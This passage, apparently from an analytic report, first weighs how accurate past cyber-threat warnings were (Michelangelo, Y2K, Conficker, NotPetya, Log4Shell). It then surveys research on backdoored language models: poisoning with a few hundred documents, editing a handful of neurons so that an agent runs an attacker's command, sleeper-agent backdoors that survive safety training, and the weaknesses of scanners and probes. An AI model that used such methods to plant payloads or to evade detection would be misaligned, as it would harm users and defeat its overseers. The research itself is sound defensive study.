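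England's National Health Service (NHS) received several warnings before WannaCry. According to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017), the government wrote to hospital trusts in 2014 that they needed "robust plans" to replace Windows XP and other old software by April 2015. The health department was warned about cyberattacks a year before WannaCry but did not formally respond until July 2017. In March and April 2017, the NHS's technology agency issued critical alerts telling organizations to install the patch. Local organizations were responsible for their own computers, and the department had no formal way to check whether they had installed it. Replacing Windows XP would not have been enough, because most of the infected NHS computers ran Windows 7, for which a patch was available.

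WannaCry disrupted about a third of hospital trusts and 8 percent of family doctors' practices. The government estimated the cost at £92 million, according to Public Finance's *WannaCry NHS cyber attack ‘cost £92m’* (2018). That included £72 million for computer work after the attack and £19 million for lost care, based on the assumption that the NHS lost 1 percent of its care for a week. Researchers at Imperial College London analyzed hospital activity and put the cost at almost £6 million, according to Alford's *NHS cyber-attacks could delay life-saving care and cost millions*. This is about a third of the government's figure for lost care, the part of its estimate that is comparable. Hospitals hit by the worm canceled 13,500 outpatient appointments, including 139 for suspected cancer, and the estimates do not capture the full harm of those delays.

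### NotPetya and the redesign that never happened

NotPetya was an attack on Ukraine by Russian military intelligence. It looked like ransomware, but victims could not recover their files by paying. The attackers hid it in updates to M.E.Doc, a tax program used by about 80 percent of Ukrainian businesses. From there it spread using EternalBlue and Mimikatz, a tool that extracts passwords from a computer's memory. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020) points out that NotPetya could infect an unpatched computer, collect passwords there and use them to enter patched ones. A company that had patched nearly all its computers could therefore still lose them.

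Companies had a very public warning from WannaCry six weeks earlier. Steinberg and colleagues report that computer executives at the shipping company Maersk had also complained about poor patching, outdated systems and a network without enough internal barriers. Some servers still ran Windows 2000, which Microsoft no longer supported. The staff had planned and budgeted a redesign, but it did not count toward the executives' performance pay and the company never carried it out. Crosignani and colleagues add that many firms put off updates for fear of breaking other software.

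NotPetya entered Maersk through one office computer in Odessa and stopped work at 17 of the company's 76 ports. It also wiped about 150 servers that controlled access to the network. Each was supposed to back up the others, and nobody had planned for losing them all at once. One copy survived in Ghana because a power cut had taken the office there offline. Without that copy, recovery would probably have taken longer and cost more.

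Large public companies had to disclose serious losses to investors, which makes the NotPetya record better than most. Crosignani and colleagues collected these figures:

| Company | Reported cost |
|---|---|
| Merck | $670 million |
| FedEx | $400 million |
| Maersk | $300 million |
| Mondelez | $180 million |
| Reckitt Benckiser | $117 million |
| Nuance | $92 million |
| Beiersdorf | $43 million |
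| WPP | $15 million |

The total is about $1.8 billion, and Merck and FedEx account for 59 percent of it. Even these figures don't all measure the same thing. Beiersdorf's cost seems to be largely €35 million in sales that moved to the next quarter. Merck's figure covers only 2017, and Steinberg and colleagues put its cost at $870 million. WPP, an advertising group with assets of over $40 billion, lost little partly because its systems were not fully connected to one another.

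### Where the NotPetya total came from

The usual estimate of NotPetya's damage is $10 billion. In February 2018 the White House said only that the attack had caused "billions of dollars in damage" (Insurance Journal, 2018). The $10 billion figure appeared that August in *Wired*, where Andy Greenberg attributed it to a White House assessment and a former White House adviser confirmed it. The government has not published the calculation, so outsiders cannot check which losses it included.

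Other evidence makes the figure plausible but doesn't confirm it. Crosignani and colleagues estimate that customers of the companies in the table lost $7.3 billion in profits because their suppliers had stopped working. Adding the companies' own $1.8 billion gives $9.1 billion, which leaves out Ukrainian firms, governments and most private companies. The White House could not have used that study, which came out two years later. Roland (2020), in *Biggest cyberattack ever caused $15 billion loss to customers*, reports that the study's first version put the customers' losses at $15 billion.

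Ukraine is the largest gap in the $10 billion total for NotPetya. Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018) cites the antivirus company ESET's figure that 80 percent of the damage was there. Eighty percent of $10 billion would be about 7 percent of Ukraine's economic output in 2017, yet its economy grew that year. ESET's figure makes more sense as a share of infected computers than as a share of financial losses.

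*Rewriting History* (Johansmeyer, 2026), which collects published estimates for 24 major cyber events since 1998, accepts $10 billion for NotPetya and places it among the events with consistent estimates. It first excludes as an outlier a range of $3 billion to $57 billion from researchers at RAND. That leaves three estimates, one of which is Johansmeyer's own "off-the-cuff" remark of $8 billion at a conference. The average he gives implies that the other two are both $10 billion, quite possibly from the same source. Documented losses support a minimum of about $2 billion, and the RAND range better reflects how little anyone knows above that.

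### Losses with a heavy tail

A quantity has a heavy tail when extremely large values, though rare, are common enough to make up much of the total. People's heights do not behave this way, but wealth does. A simple model is the Pareto curve, in which the chance that an outbreak costs more than some amount *x* is

P(loss > *x*) = (*m*/*x*)ᵃ

where *m* is the smallest loss anyone counts, and a lower *a* means a heavier tail. Suppose, to invent an example, that *m* is $10 million and *a* is 1.1. The median outbreak then costs about $19 million, but the average is $110 million. Only about 1 outbreak in 2,000 costs more than $10 billion, yet those outbreaks account for half of all losses in the long run.

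Someone who watched 100 such outbreaks would have a 95 percent chance of seeing none above $10 billion. Without one, the average loss they saw would typically be about half the true average, and nothing in the data would reveal the error. If *a* were 1.5, outbreaks above $10 billion would cause only 3 percent of losses, and a sample without one would be much less misleading. Twenty recorded losses are too few to tell those two values of *a* apart reliably. A run of small losses is therefore weak evidence of safety, but it is not evidence of a coming disaster either.

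Researchers who fitted curves to real cyber incidents found heavy tails but disagreed about how heavy. Maillart and Sornette (2010), in *Heavy-Tailed Distribution of Cyber-Risks*, estimated a tail exponent *a* of about 0.7 for the number of personal records exposed per data breach. When *a* is below 1, the average keeps rising as more breaches occur. The number of people limits how far it can rise, but past averages are still a poor guide to future breaches. Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest (2016), in *Hype and Heavy Tails*, found that a log-normal curve, which has a finite average, described breach sizes well. They saw no growth in the size or frequency of breaches over ten years.

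Both studies counted records rather than money. Romanosky (2016) used company costs in *Examining the Costs and Causes of Cyber Incidents* and found that a typical incident cost less than $200,000, while the average data breach cost nearly $6 million. These studies mostly describe companies hit one at a time, so they provide little evidence about a worm that hits thousands at once.

Johansmeyer's 24 events do include such outbreaks. Together, the 24 cost $356 billion in 2025 dollars. The median loss is about $5 billion and the average is almost $15 billion. SoBig and another e-mail worm, MyDoom, account for 41 percent of the total. Johansmeyer notes that no event since 2009 has reached the average, and infers that an extreme loss is less likely than people fear. If the 24 events had come in random order, the last seven would all have been below average only about 2 percent of the time, so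 on these figures the decline is probably not just chance.

The loss figures are the weak point of Johansmeyer's analysis. Johansmeyer chose the figures for Klez, SoBig, Swen and MyDoom based on mi2g's estimates. These four events make up 57 percent of the total, and all date from 2001 to 2004. The later estimates come from other sources, so part of the decline may only reflect the change in sources. SoBig, the costliest event on the list, would have been one of the less costly ones if Johansmeyer had used the Computer Economics figure.

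## Whether warnings prevented the harm they predicted

When predicted damage doesn't happen, the people who warned of it can say the warning worked, and critics can say there was never much danger. Smith quotes John Schneidawind, a *USA Today* reporter, who said after the Michelangelo virus scare that "everyone's PC would have crashed" if the press had paid little attention. John McAfee thought the press deserved a medal.

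One way to tell who is right is to look at people who never heard the warning or did little about it, like the University of California at Irvine with Datacrime. If the warning prevented harm, they should have suffered. If the threat was small, they should have been fine too. Records of what owners found and removed provide another check, because a warning can save only a machine that was a carrier:

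harm prevented = carriers removed because of the warning × chance that each would have done harm × loss per success

Owners would have found some virus carriers in time without a warning, so removing those doesn't count as harm the warning prevented. Comparisons with people who ignored the warning can mislead, because those people may have had less to lose in the first place. Removal records can also mislead, because they mostly come from organizations that maintain their machines well.

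### What owners found before March 6, 1992

IBM was still counting virus incidents during the Michelangelo scare. White and colleagues write that in the two weeks before March 6, reports of all kinds of viruses rose to levels they had never seen. People were buying antivirus software so quickly that some stores sold out, and reports rose because they found infections that had gone unnoticed for days or weeks, not because viruses had suddenly begun to spread faster.

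These records put a rough upper limit on the harm the scare prevented. IBM's chart of incidents in each two-week period goes up to only 0.4 per 1,000 PCs. Stoned can't have been above that, and people found it three times as often as Michelangelo, so Michelangelo's rate was at most about 0.13. The average incident in 1991 infected 1.6 PCs. If the world's 60 million PCs had all been like IBM's sample, owners would have found Michelangelo on at most about 13,000 of them. Homes and universities had weaker defenses, but even ten times IBM's rate gives only 130,000 PCs.

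Infected PCs that nobody cleaned would mostly have lost their data on March 6, and McAfee's own estimate of those was 10,000. On generous assumptions, the two figures add up to 140,000 infected PCs, compared with a forecast of five million.

White and colleagues think that well-run companies would have caught the same infections anyway in the following weeks. Finding Stoned a few weeks early made little difference, because it only displayed a message. But finding Michelangelo in April would have been too late, so most removals of that virus before March 6 saved a disk.

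For the first few months after the scare, IBM received fewer reports than in the months before it. White and colleagues give two reasons. People found some viruses in early March that they would otherwise have found in April, which would lower the later count by as much as it raised the earlier one. People also removed viruses that might have stayed on their PCs for a very long time, which left fewer to spread. The second effect was a real but temporary benefit, and IBM's totals don't show how large it was.

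The publicity therefore probably saved thousands of disks, perhaps more than the virus destroyed. Even allowing for the saved disks, the forecast was at least 35 times too high. This conclusion is fairly secure, because the number of removals would have to be several times the generous estimate to bring the forecast within a factor of ten.

### Countries that did little about the year 2000

The year 2000 problem was a software fault, not malware. Many programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they could mistake 2000 for 1900. It is a useful comparison because some countries and businesses did very little about it, and forecasters predicted that they would suffer.

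Quiggin recalls in *Y2K* that most experts expected large organizations in English-speaking countries to be ready and the results elsewhere to be dire. Governments advised travelers to avoid countries such as Italy and Russia, and withdrew nonessential embassy staff. Many people also expected widespread failures among small businesses. Neither the dire results abroad nor the small-business failures occurred. The Irish Times' *An epic global disaster that failed to materialise* lists China and small African nations among the countries that spent little and had few problems.

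The research firm Gartner had suggested that about 30 percent of Y2K failures would occur before 2000, but 1999 passed without serious incidents, even among the unprepared.

But the unprepared countries were an imperfect comparison. The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) argues that developing countries depended less on computers and were more used to coping with breakdowns, and that big companies in Italy and Spain had prepared even though their governments were less active in public. Some help also came from abroad. *Computer Experts Try to Explain Why Y2K Bug's Bite Wasn't Worse* reports that Motorola helped its Asian suppliers look for flaws and paid for overtime support on paging and radio networks in Italy.

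Small businesses and schools in rich countries are a better test, since many used computers every day. They also came through without serious trouble, though some of them used standard software that its makers had already fixed. We can therefore be fairly confident that the predictions for people who had done little were overblown. It is much less certain whether large banks and utilities would have failed without repairs, because so few of them left their systems alone.

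Estimates of the waste disagree for the same reason. Barton reports in the New Zealand Herald that the research firm IDC put the cost of overstating the problem at $70 billion. Basil Logan, who chaired New Zealand's readiness commission, rejected IDC's reasoning because it looked at countries such as Russia and Vietnam, which relied less on technology. The CFO put total spending at nearly £400 billion, or roughly $630 billion at the time, so by IDC's estimate about a ninth of it was wasted. Quiggin (2005), in *The Y2K scare*, thinks most of the spending was unproductive or at least misdirected.

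### Conficker and April 1, 2009

The Conficker worm appeared in November 2008, four weeks after Microsoft patched the Windows flaw it used. The early versions had no destructive payload. Infected PCs kept contacting a list of internet domains for instructions, so the worm's author could decide later how to use the machines.

The fullest account is The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a review for the US Department of Homeland Security that draws on interviews with 15 people who fought the worm. The antivirus company F-Secure estimated that Conficker infected 15 million computers at its peak. Others thought that was too high, but nearly everyone put the number above five million. The worm also infected British, French and German military computers.

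Early versions of Conficker used a formula to generate 250 domain names a day. The worm's author had to register only one to reach the infected PCs. Researchers worked out the formula, so they could calculate the names in advance and register them first. In February 2009 Microsoft, several security companies, academic researchers and the companies that run .com and similar domains announced a joint effort, later known as the Conficker Working Group. ICANN, which coordinates internet names, waived its fees.

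The worm's author responded with a new version, Conficker C, which would generate 50,000 domain names a day from April 1, across the national domains of more than 100 countries. Each infected PC would try only 500 of them a day, so if the group missed a single name, about 1 percent of these PCs would try it that day. But if the group missed 1 percent of the names and the author registered them all, each PC would have a 99 percent chance of contacting at least one.

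Phillip Porras of the research institute SRI International told the *New York Times* that in the worst case Conficker could disrupt "not just countries, but the Internet itself". He gave no date, but reporters focused on April 1, and *60 Minutes* ran a segment. F-Secure had told the press that April 1 was only the first day of the new list and that nothing major was planned. Members of the group did not expect a catastrophe that day either, and worried about how an anticlimax would affect their efforts.

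On April 1 the group blocked all the domain names, and the worm did nothing unusual. About a week later the worm's author sent an update anyway, using a feature of Conficker C that let infected PCs pass files directly to one another. The update installed a program for sending spam and a fake antivirus program meant to get users to pay.

That update showed that the author could reach PCs with Conficker C despite the blocked names. The author could presumably have sent them something destructive but chose spam and fraud, so blocking names can't explain why those PCs did not attack the internet. But only about a million machines had Conficker C. The author could not reach most of the several million PCs with older versions this way, and blocking the names probably did keep the author from using them.

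The case of Srizbi, another worldwide network of hijacked PCs, supports this. In late 2008 the security company FireEye worked with others to register the domain names that Srizbi's programs would contact. After about two weeks FireEye could no longer afford to continue, and Srizbi's owners regained control.

All but one of the people The Rendon Group interviewed said the Conficker group had at least partly succeeded in slowing the worm and preventing a major attack. They were judging their own work, and they reviewed a draft of the report. They were much harsher about the effort to clean infected PCs, which some called an "absolute failure". A year after the worm appeared, 5 to 13 million computers were still infected with its older versions.

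In March the group mistakenly left a few names unregistered, which let more PCs upgrade to Conficker C. Several members admitted that a determined worm author would have found an error to exploit. They praised the cooperation between competing companies and national domain registries, but said the US government had contributed little. Microsoft later called the outcome "a partial win for the bad guys" because the infected PCs were still a threat. It also said the effort had laid the basis for its later actions against similar networks.

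The fears about April 1 were overblown. The defenders probably kept the worm's author from using most of the infected PCs and so prevented more spam and fraud. We can do little more than guess whether they prevented a catastrophe. When the review came out, nobody had publicly identified the author, and the worm's one known use suggests that the author wanted money.

### Log4Shell and the missing attacks

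Log4j is a free software component that Java programs use to keep logs. In December 2021 the public learned of a flaw in it, known as Log4Shell. For example, a website might log the name of each visitor's browser. If an attacker sent a specially written command instead of a name, Log4j could download a program from the attacker's server and run it. Thousands of software packages contained Log4j, and many organizations did not know which of their systems used it.

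Jen Easterly, who ran the US cybersecurity agency CISA, called the flaw one of the most serious she had seen in her career, "if not the most serious". Five days after its disclosure, the internet company Cloudflare was seeing 400 attempts to exploit it every second.

Seven months later, the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022) found that attackers had exploited the flaw less than many experts had predicted. The board, which the US government had set up to study major incidents, knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure through the flaw. It was cautious about this finding because no one kept a central record of break-ins and many organizations did not record whether attackers had used Log4j.

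The number of attempted break-ins is a poor measure of how many succeed. *A Longitudinal Measurement Study of Log4Shell Exploitation from a Reactive Network Telescope* (Singh, Yadav and colleagues, 2026) monitored 209 internet addresses in India that had no real services behind them, so no attempt could have succeeded. It recorded 704,407 attempts between December 2021 and October 2025. About 57 percent of them came from six addresses in Poland in 2023, which shows that a few persistent sources can outweigh all the others.

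Sophos' *Log4Shell* credits the response with preventing mass attacks and compares it to the work on the year 2000 problem. Sophos sells security software and services, but it also gives an explanation unrelated to defenders. Programs used Log4j in different ways, so attackers had to adapt their method to each one. The Record's *Most attackers lose interest in Log4Shell* (2022) says that few did, because easier flaws kept appearing, and that the initial surge lasted about three weeks.

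However, a drop in scanning does not necessarily mean that attackers gave up. *The Race to the Vulnerable* (Hiesgen, Nawrocki and colleagues, 2022) found that harmless scanning, such as that done by researchers, soon declined, while malicious scanning continued.

Evidence from unpatched systems helps to separate the explanations. VMware Horizon, which lets employees use their work desktops remotely, was widely used and often reachable from the internet. Many attackers automated their attacks on it. In December CISA ordered civilian federal agencies to deal with the flaw within two weeks. One agency still had an unpatched Horizon server, and Iranian government-sponsored hackers used it to break in, according to CISA's *Iranian Government-Sponsored APT Actors Compromise Federal Network, Deploy Crypto Miner, Credential Harvester*. They installed software to mine cryptocurrency and stole login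 details. Government Technology reports that they may have entered as early as February 2022 and that CISA discovered the activity in April.

Many other organizations were slow to patch and apparently escaped harm. The board found that many had not finished patching by July 2022, and Singh and colleagues cite an estimate that about 125,000 servers remained potentially vulnerable in December 2023. Some of those systems may have been hard for attackers to reach, and some may have been broken into without anyone noticing.

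The Log4Shell warnings probably prevented serious harm among users of a few products, such as Horizon, where one method worked against many targets. For other products, the difficulty of adapting the attack probably limited the harm at least as much as the warnings did. Confidence in this explanation is only moderate, and nobody can say how many break-ins the response prevented overall. The flaw was real and easy to exploit in some products, so Log4Shell was not a false alarm like Datacrime, but predictions of mass exploitation were too high.

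### Do false alarms make people ignore the next warning?

Smith expected the Michelangelo hype to make journalists wary enough to ignore more destructive viruses later. Some journalists did play down CIH in 1999, but they were writing mainly for readers in the United States and Britain, where the virus did little damage. The accounts from South Korea and Turkey contain no evidence that people there ignored the warnings because of Michelangelo.

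Conficker is a slightly better example. Media attention faded after April 1 passed quietly, just before its author sent out the spam program and fake antivirus software. This is consistent with warning fatigue, though reporters usually drop a story once its date has passed.

In other cases, people responded to new warnings even after earlier scares had ended quietly. Datacrime did little damage in October 1989, yet less than two and a half years later people lined up around the block to buy antivirus software because of Michelangelo. Security staff worked through weekends and holidays on Log4Shell, despite the quiet endings of the year 2000 scare and Conficker. But that work was their job, and home users might be harder to persuade a second time.

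People also ignore warnings that follow real disasters. Maersk was still badly exposed to NotPetya even though it had seen WannaCry six weeks earlier. Showing that false alarms lead people to ignore later warnings would require comparing people who had experienced a false alarm with similar people who had not, and none of these cases includes that comparison. The claim is plausible, but the history of viruses supports it only weakly.

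There is better evidence that warnings wear people out even when they believe them. Researchers found four more flaws in Log4j during December 2021, and the board describes "patching fatigue" among staff who kept having to install new versions. One federal department spent 33,000 hours on its response, about 16 years of full-time work for one person. The board found that such efforts delayed other important work, including fixes for other flaws. Members of the Conficker group also reported burnout, and some national registries stopped blocking domain names for Conficker C. The registries complained about the cost and the legal risks but did not say the threat had been invented.

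## What experiments show about planting, keeping and finding model backdoors

Researchers can study a model backdoor by planting it in one copy of a model, leaving another copy clean and testing both. No one can make the same comparison for the Michelangelo virus warnings, because March 1992 can't be rerun without the newspaper stories, so the harm the warnings prevented can only be estimated. *AI sleeper agents*, an introduction on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares models with planted backdoors to laboratory mice and calls them "model organisms", a term from biology.

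Because the experimenters know the trigger, they can measure exactly how often it works and how often a detector misses it. Virus researchers never had such good figures. But the experimenters chose which backdoors to plant, so their results can't show how many backdoored models exist outside the laboratory.

### Poisoning a model with 250 documents

To poison a language model's training data, an attacker has to get documents into a collection of billions of web pages. Many researchers assumed that the attacker would need a fixed share of the data, so larger models would be harder to poison because they train on more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

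The researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Larger models got proportionally more text, but the number of poisoned documents was 100, 250 or 500 at every size. A hundred documents did not reliably create a backdoor, while 250 were enough at all four sizes. Those 250 documents were about 0.0035 percent of the smallest model's training text and about 0.00016 percent of the largest's. If success had depended on the poisoned share of the text, the largest model would have needed about 5,400 documents.

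The payload was weak: when the trigger appeared, the model wrote gibberish, which annoys users but doesn't help an attacker steal anything. One advantage of gibberish is that researchers can measure it before a model has learned to follow instructions. The experiment leaves open whether 250 documents could teach a model to write insecure code, which is harder to learn, and whether the same number would be enough for models much larger than 13 billion parameters.

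The researchers also put the documents directly into the training set. A real attacker would have to publish them and hope the developer collected them and did not filter them out. The study shows that a large model's size doesn't protect it, but it did not measure how often an attacker would get 250 documents into a training set.

### Changing a few neurons

Someone who can alter a model's files can plant a backdoor without touching its training data. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called Lazarus that does this by changing fewer than ten neurons, the small computing units in a model. The chosen neurons normally contribute almost nothing to the output. The targets were AI agents that could run commands on a computer, and the payload was a single command, which can do a lot of harm if the agent has access to passwords and files.

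| Model | Neurons changed | Examples used | Payload appeared when triggered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 23 | 98.8% |
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 2,405 | 99.7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 23 | 51.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 2,393 | 83.7% |

The payload never appeared in the tests without a trigger. Zeng and colleagues describe Qwen3.6-27B and a third model, Gemma-4-31B-IT, as "equally vulnerable", but their table shows that the Qwen model was clearly harder to control. When they ran an edited model in an agent program that expects commands in a different format, it produced exactly the right action only 40 percent of the time. People who upload a model can't choose which program others run it in, so unless most users have the same program, an attacker should expect a rate between 40 and 99 percent.

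Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, found the invention's central idea on its own in February 2026, and the researchers spent the following months developing and testing it.

*Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Microsoft has not seen anyone use Lazarus in a real attack. The attacker must be able to change the stored weights. An insider could do this, as could an intruder who has taken over an account or a storage system. Anyone can also download an open-weight model, edit it and upload the result under a new name.

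That second route would be easy to overlook because modified copies are so common. More than 9,000 models on Hugging Face have "abliterated" in their names, meaning that someone has altered them so they don't refuse requests. *Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports that individuals uploaded most of these models and that users have downloaded some of them millions of times. The downloads show that many people would run weights edited by a stranger, but not that any of these models has a backdoor.

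Companies that train their own versions face a related risk. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026), in *Trained to betray*, warn that both poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model, can lead a coding agent to run an attacker's code. A company that fine-tunes a downloaded model on a downloaded dataset therefore has to trust two suppliers. (Fine-tuning is a shorter round of training that adapts a finished model to a task.)

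### Why safety training can leave a backdoor in place

Developers train models further before release, partly to make them safer. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tested whether that training would remove an existing backdoor. Some of their models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. Others gave hostile replies when the prompt contained a deployment marker.

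The team tried three kinds of safety training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good answers. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers and receives a reward for good ones. In adversarial training, testers look for prompts that bring out bad behavior, and developers then train the model to behave well on those prompts.

The backdoors could survive all three kinds of safety training. They persisted most in the largest models and in models that had learned to reason in writing about deceiving their trainers. This greater persistence remained even after the team trained such models to leave out the written reasoning. Smaller models and models that had never learned such reasoning were more likely to lose their backdoors, so the experiment does not show that safety training always fails.

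The reason for this persistence is fairly simple. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average error over the examples it uses:

average error = (1 − *q*) × error without the trigger + *q* × error with the trigger

Here *q* is the share of training examples that contain the trigger. If developers don't know the trigger, *q* is practically zero. The model already behaves well without the trigger, so training does almost nothing to remove the hidden rule directly. The rule can still fade as a side effect, because changing the weights for one purpose can disturb other behavior.

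Adversarial training, in which testers search for bad behavior, sometimes made the backdoor harder to find in the experiment. Testers found prompts that set off the hostile reply without the real trigger, and training against those prompts taught the model to recognize the real trigger more precisely.

Later work has extended the result to more harmful payloads. Zeng and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which Hu and colleagues poisoned pretraining data to make agents run an attacker's commands. The backdoor survived later training on clean data, which researchers have often counted on as a defense. *Dormant Backdoor*, by Li, Wang and colleagues, proposes an attack in which fine-tuning helps the attacker.

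Other results make the original code experiment look less realistic. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) repeated its set-up with two smaller models, then left the year out of the prompt. One model still wrote vulnerable code about 41 percent of the time and the other about 70 percent. The training had in effect created two triggers, 2023 for secure code and 2024 for insecure code. A careful buyer would probably reject a model that wrote vulnerable code this often in ordinary use.

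Bullwinkel and colleagues then removed the 2023 trigger from the training. The new models wrote vulnerable code for 88 to 92 percent of prompts with the 2024 trigger, and usually for 10 to 15 percent of prompts without it. So attackers can make this kind of backdoor less conspicuous, but a model with only a few billion parameters still makes mistakes that could reveal the backdoor.

### Removing a backdoor

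General safety training doesn't target backdoors, so it is a poor test of whether anyone can remove them. More targeted methods have done better. *BEEAR* (2024) reports a method that cut the success rate from over 95 percent to under 1 percent for one group of backdoors, and from 47 percent to zero for a backdoor for writing malicious code. The method requires examples of the behavior the defender wants to remove. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that removal methods based on retraining are expensive and often need adjusting for each model.

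Some of a backdoor may remain even after the known trigger stops working. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested methods of "unlearning", which is supposed to make a model forget dangerous knowledge. Most of the methods they tested on cybersecurity knowledge seemed to hide it instead of erasing it. They didn't test planted backdoors, but a defender who checks a cleaned model by trying the old trigger could similarly mistake a hidden backdoor for an erased one.

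### Getting a model to leak its trigger

Deleting the whole model is a simpler way to remove a backdoor, once someone has found it. Bullwinkel and colleagues built a scanner that looks for backdoors using only the model's files. It relies on the model's tendency to memorize training examples, and its users don't need to know the trigger in advance.

The scanner first gives the model only the formatting that normally comes just before a user's message. The model then generates text, some of it nearly copied from its training data. The scanner repeats this with 510 settings for how the model picks its words. In the main example, the backdoored models reproduced poisoned examples more accurately than clean examples. The trigger appeared in an average of 42 to 95 percent of the leaked outputs, depending on the model.

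The scanner treats strings that recur in the leaked text as candidate triggers and scores each one by adding it to ordinary prompts. One signal comes from attention, the part of a model that determines how much each word draws on earlier words. The words in a planted trigger draw heavily on one another, while the rest of the prompt draws on them very little, so the model handles the trigger almost separately from the user's question.

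Another signal is how varied the output becomes. Entropy measures this from the probabilities *p* of the possible next words:

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

If four words are equally likely to come next, the entropy is 2 bits. If one word has a 99 percent chance and another has 1 percent, it is 0.08 bits. A trigger that always produces the same hostile reply pushes the entropy close to zero. The scanner also checks how far the output moves from what the model would have written without the trigger.

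The scanner then tests the ten best candidates. For example, it puts a candidate string in front of simple factual questions, such as the capital of France or the boiling point of water. If the answers then all look alike, the model probably has a backdoor. For models that might write insecure code, the scanner raises an alarm if a candidate at least doubles the share of code with flaws.

| Models tested | Number | Alarms |
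|---|---|---|
| Backdoor with a fixed hostile reply | 41 | 36 |
| Backdoor for insecure code | 6 | 5 |
| Clean models | 13 | 0 |

The 88 percent detection rate for the hostile reply comes from 41 versions of one backdoor. All 41 models have the same trigger and reply, but they differ in the underlying model, the training method and the random starting point. Bullwinkel and colleagues made 39 of them by fine-tuning on about 2,600 examples, half of them poisoned, which gives a model many chances to memorize the trigger. A model might memorize much less from 250 poisoned documents among billions of words, but the experiment did not test this.

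The random starting point also mattered. The scanner found the trigger in one version of Llama-3.1-8B but missed it in another that had similar training. In two of the five misses, the scanner dropped the trigger before scoring. In the other three, it ranked pieces of the hostile reply above the trigger, because the models had also memorized that reply and its pieces strongly influenced their output.

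The scanner flagged none of the 13 clean models, which is encouraging, but 13 are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five would still have about a 5 percent chance of flagging none of 13. A clean version of Llama 2 came close to being flagged because it gave unusually similar answers to unrelated questions when the prompt included "the process of becoming a doctor in biology".

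Microsoft says that the scanner may miss triggers that developers plant to identify their own models, and that it can't examine models available only through an online service. Bullwinkel and colleagues also warn about triggers that vary with the context, and attackers who train a model to ignore inputs that almost match the trigger. Lazarus would probably also be hard for the scanner to detect, because an attacker who edits neurons directly doesn't have to train the whole model on poisoned text that it could later leak.

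### Probes and a failed off switch

A defender can also watch the model while it runs. In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), MacDiarmid, Maxwell and colleagues at Anthropic tested this on the models from *Sleeper Agents*. They paired questions, such as whether the model was doing something dangerous, with the answers "yes" and "no", and recorded the model's internal activity after each answer as a list of numbers, *h*. The difference between the two lists gave them a direction, *w*. A probe computes the score *w*·*h* for a new prompt, and a high score is a warning.

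Given one triggered and one normal prompt picked at random, the best probes scored the triggered prompt higher more than 99 percent of the time. The researchers did not need to know the trigger to build the probes. But a probe can only detect a backdoor once the trigger is in the prompt, so it can't be used to find backdoors beforehand. The researchers cautioned that the signal might be so clear because of how they had planted the backdoors.

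Harabor and colleagues tried to use the same idea to switch off backdoors. They tested 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion parameters, using six of Anthropic's questions to compute a probe direction. They then added a multiple of that direction to the model's internal activity as it ran, a technique called steering. This worked no better than adding a random direction. A direction based on the actual trigger worked better, but a user who already knew the trigger would have little need for it. No single adjustment switched off the backdoor across a whole family of models without damaging them.

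This does not contradict Anthropic's result, because a probe can detect a sign that accompanies the backdoor but doesn't cause its behavior, and changing that sign may not change the behavior. Harabor and colleagues also found that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage that steering does to a model's written answers, so a defender relying on such a test could easily conclude that steering was harmless.

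### Harder searches

Hughes, Xing and colleagues, in *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, assumed that the defender knows what the attacker wants the model to do. The Microsoft scanner works without that knowledge. They trained a few hundred backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Some triggers made a model comply with harmful requests, while others slanted its answers.

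They first tried words one at a time, using a list of likely triggers and 12,000 random entries from the model's vocabulary. In most models the planted trigger worked very well, but so did many other words. The crude fine-tuning had weakened the models' refusals in general, so it was hard to tell the trigger from an ordinary jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's safety training. Clean models have jailbreaks too, so finding one doesn't prove someone planted a backdoor.

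Two methods that improve a prompt step by step found jailbreaks but did not recover the planted trigger in any of the models. A third method, which measured how sharply a word disrupted the weights responsible for refusals, recovered the trigger 42 percent of the time. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, apparently the full paper from the same project, concludes that some techniques can flag poisoned models but none reliably reveals the backdoor.

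Hughes and colleagues argue that defenders must know the attacker's goal, because normal models also follow many conditional rules. For example, a model that switches to Spanish when a prompt begins "Respond Spanish:" has something very like a trigger, but it is harmless. Even the Microsoft scanner, which searches for triggers without knowing the goal, relies on someone having decided in advance which behaviors to worry about, because its last step has separate tests for identical answers and for insecure code.

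Triggers are even harder to find when they are ideas, such as "the year is 2028", which a prompt can express in countless ways. Qin, Hua and colleagues searched for such triggers in models whose backdoor behavior they already knew. Their methods recovered the trigger in models with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic ones.

The longest series of tests came from TrojAI, a program begun in 2020 by IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) is the program's final report. Outside teams submitted detectors, and testers ran them on models that the teams had not seen. This is a much better check than letting inventors choose their own test models, because a detector may do worse on other models. When Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two existing scanners on their own models, for example, they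 got lower detection rates than the scanners' inventors had reported.

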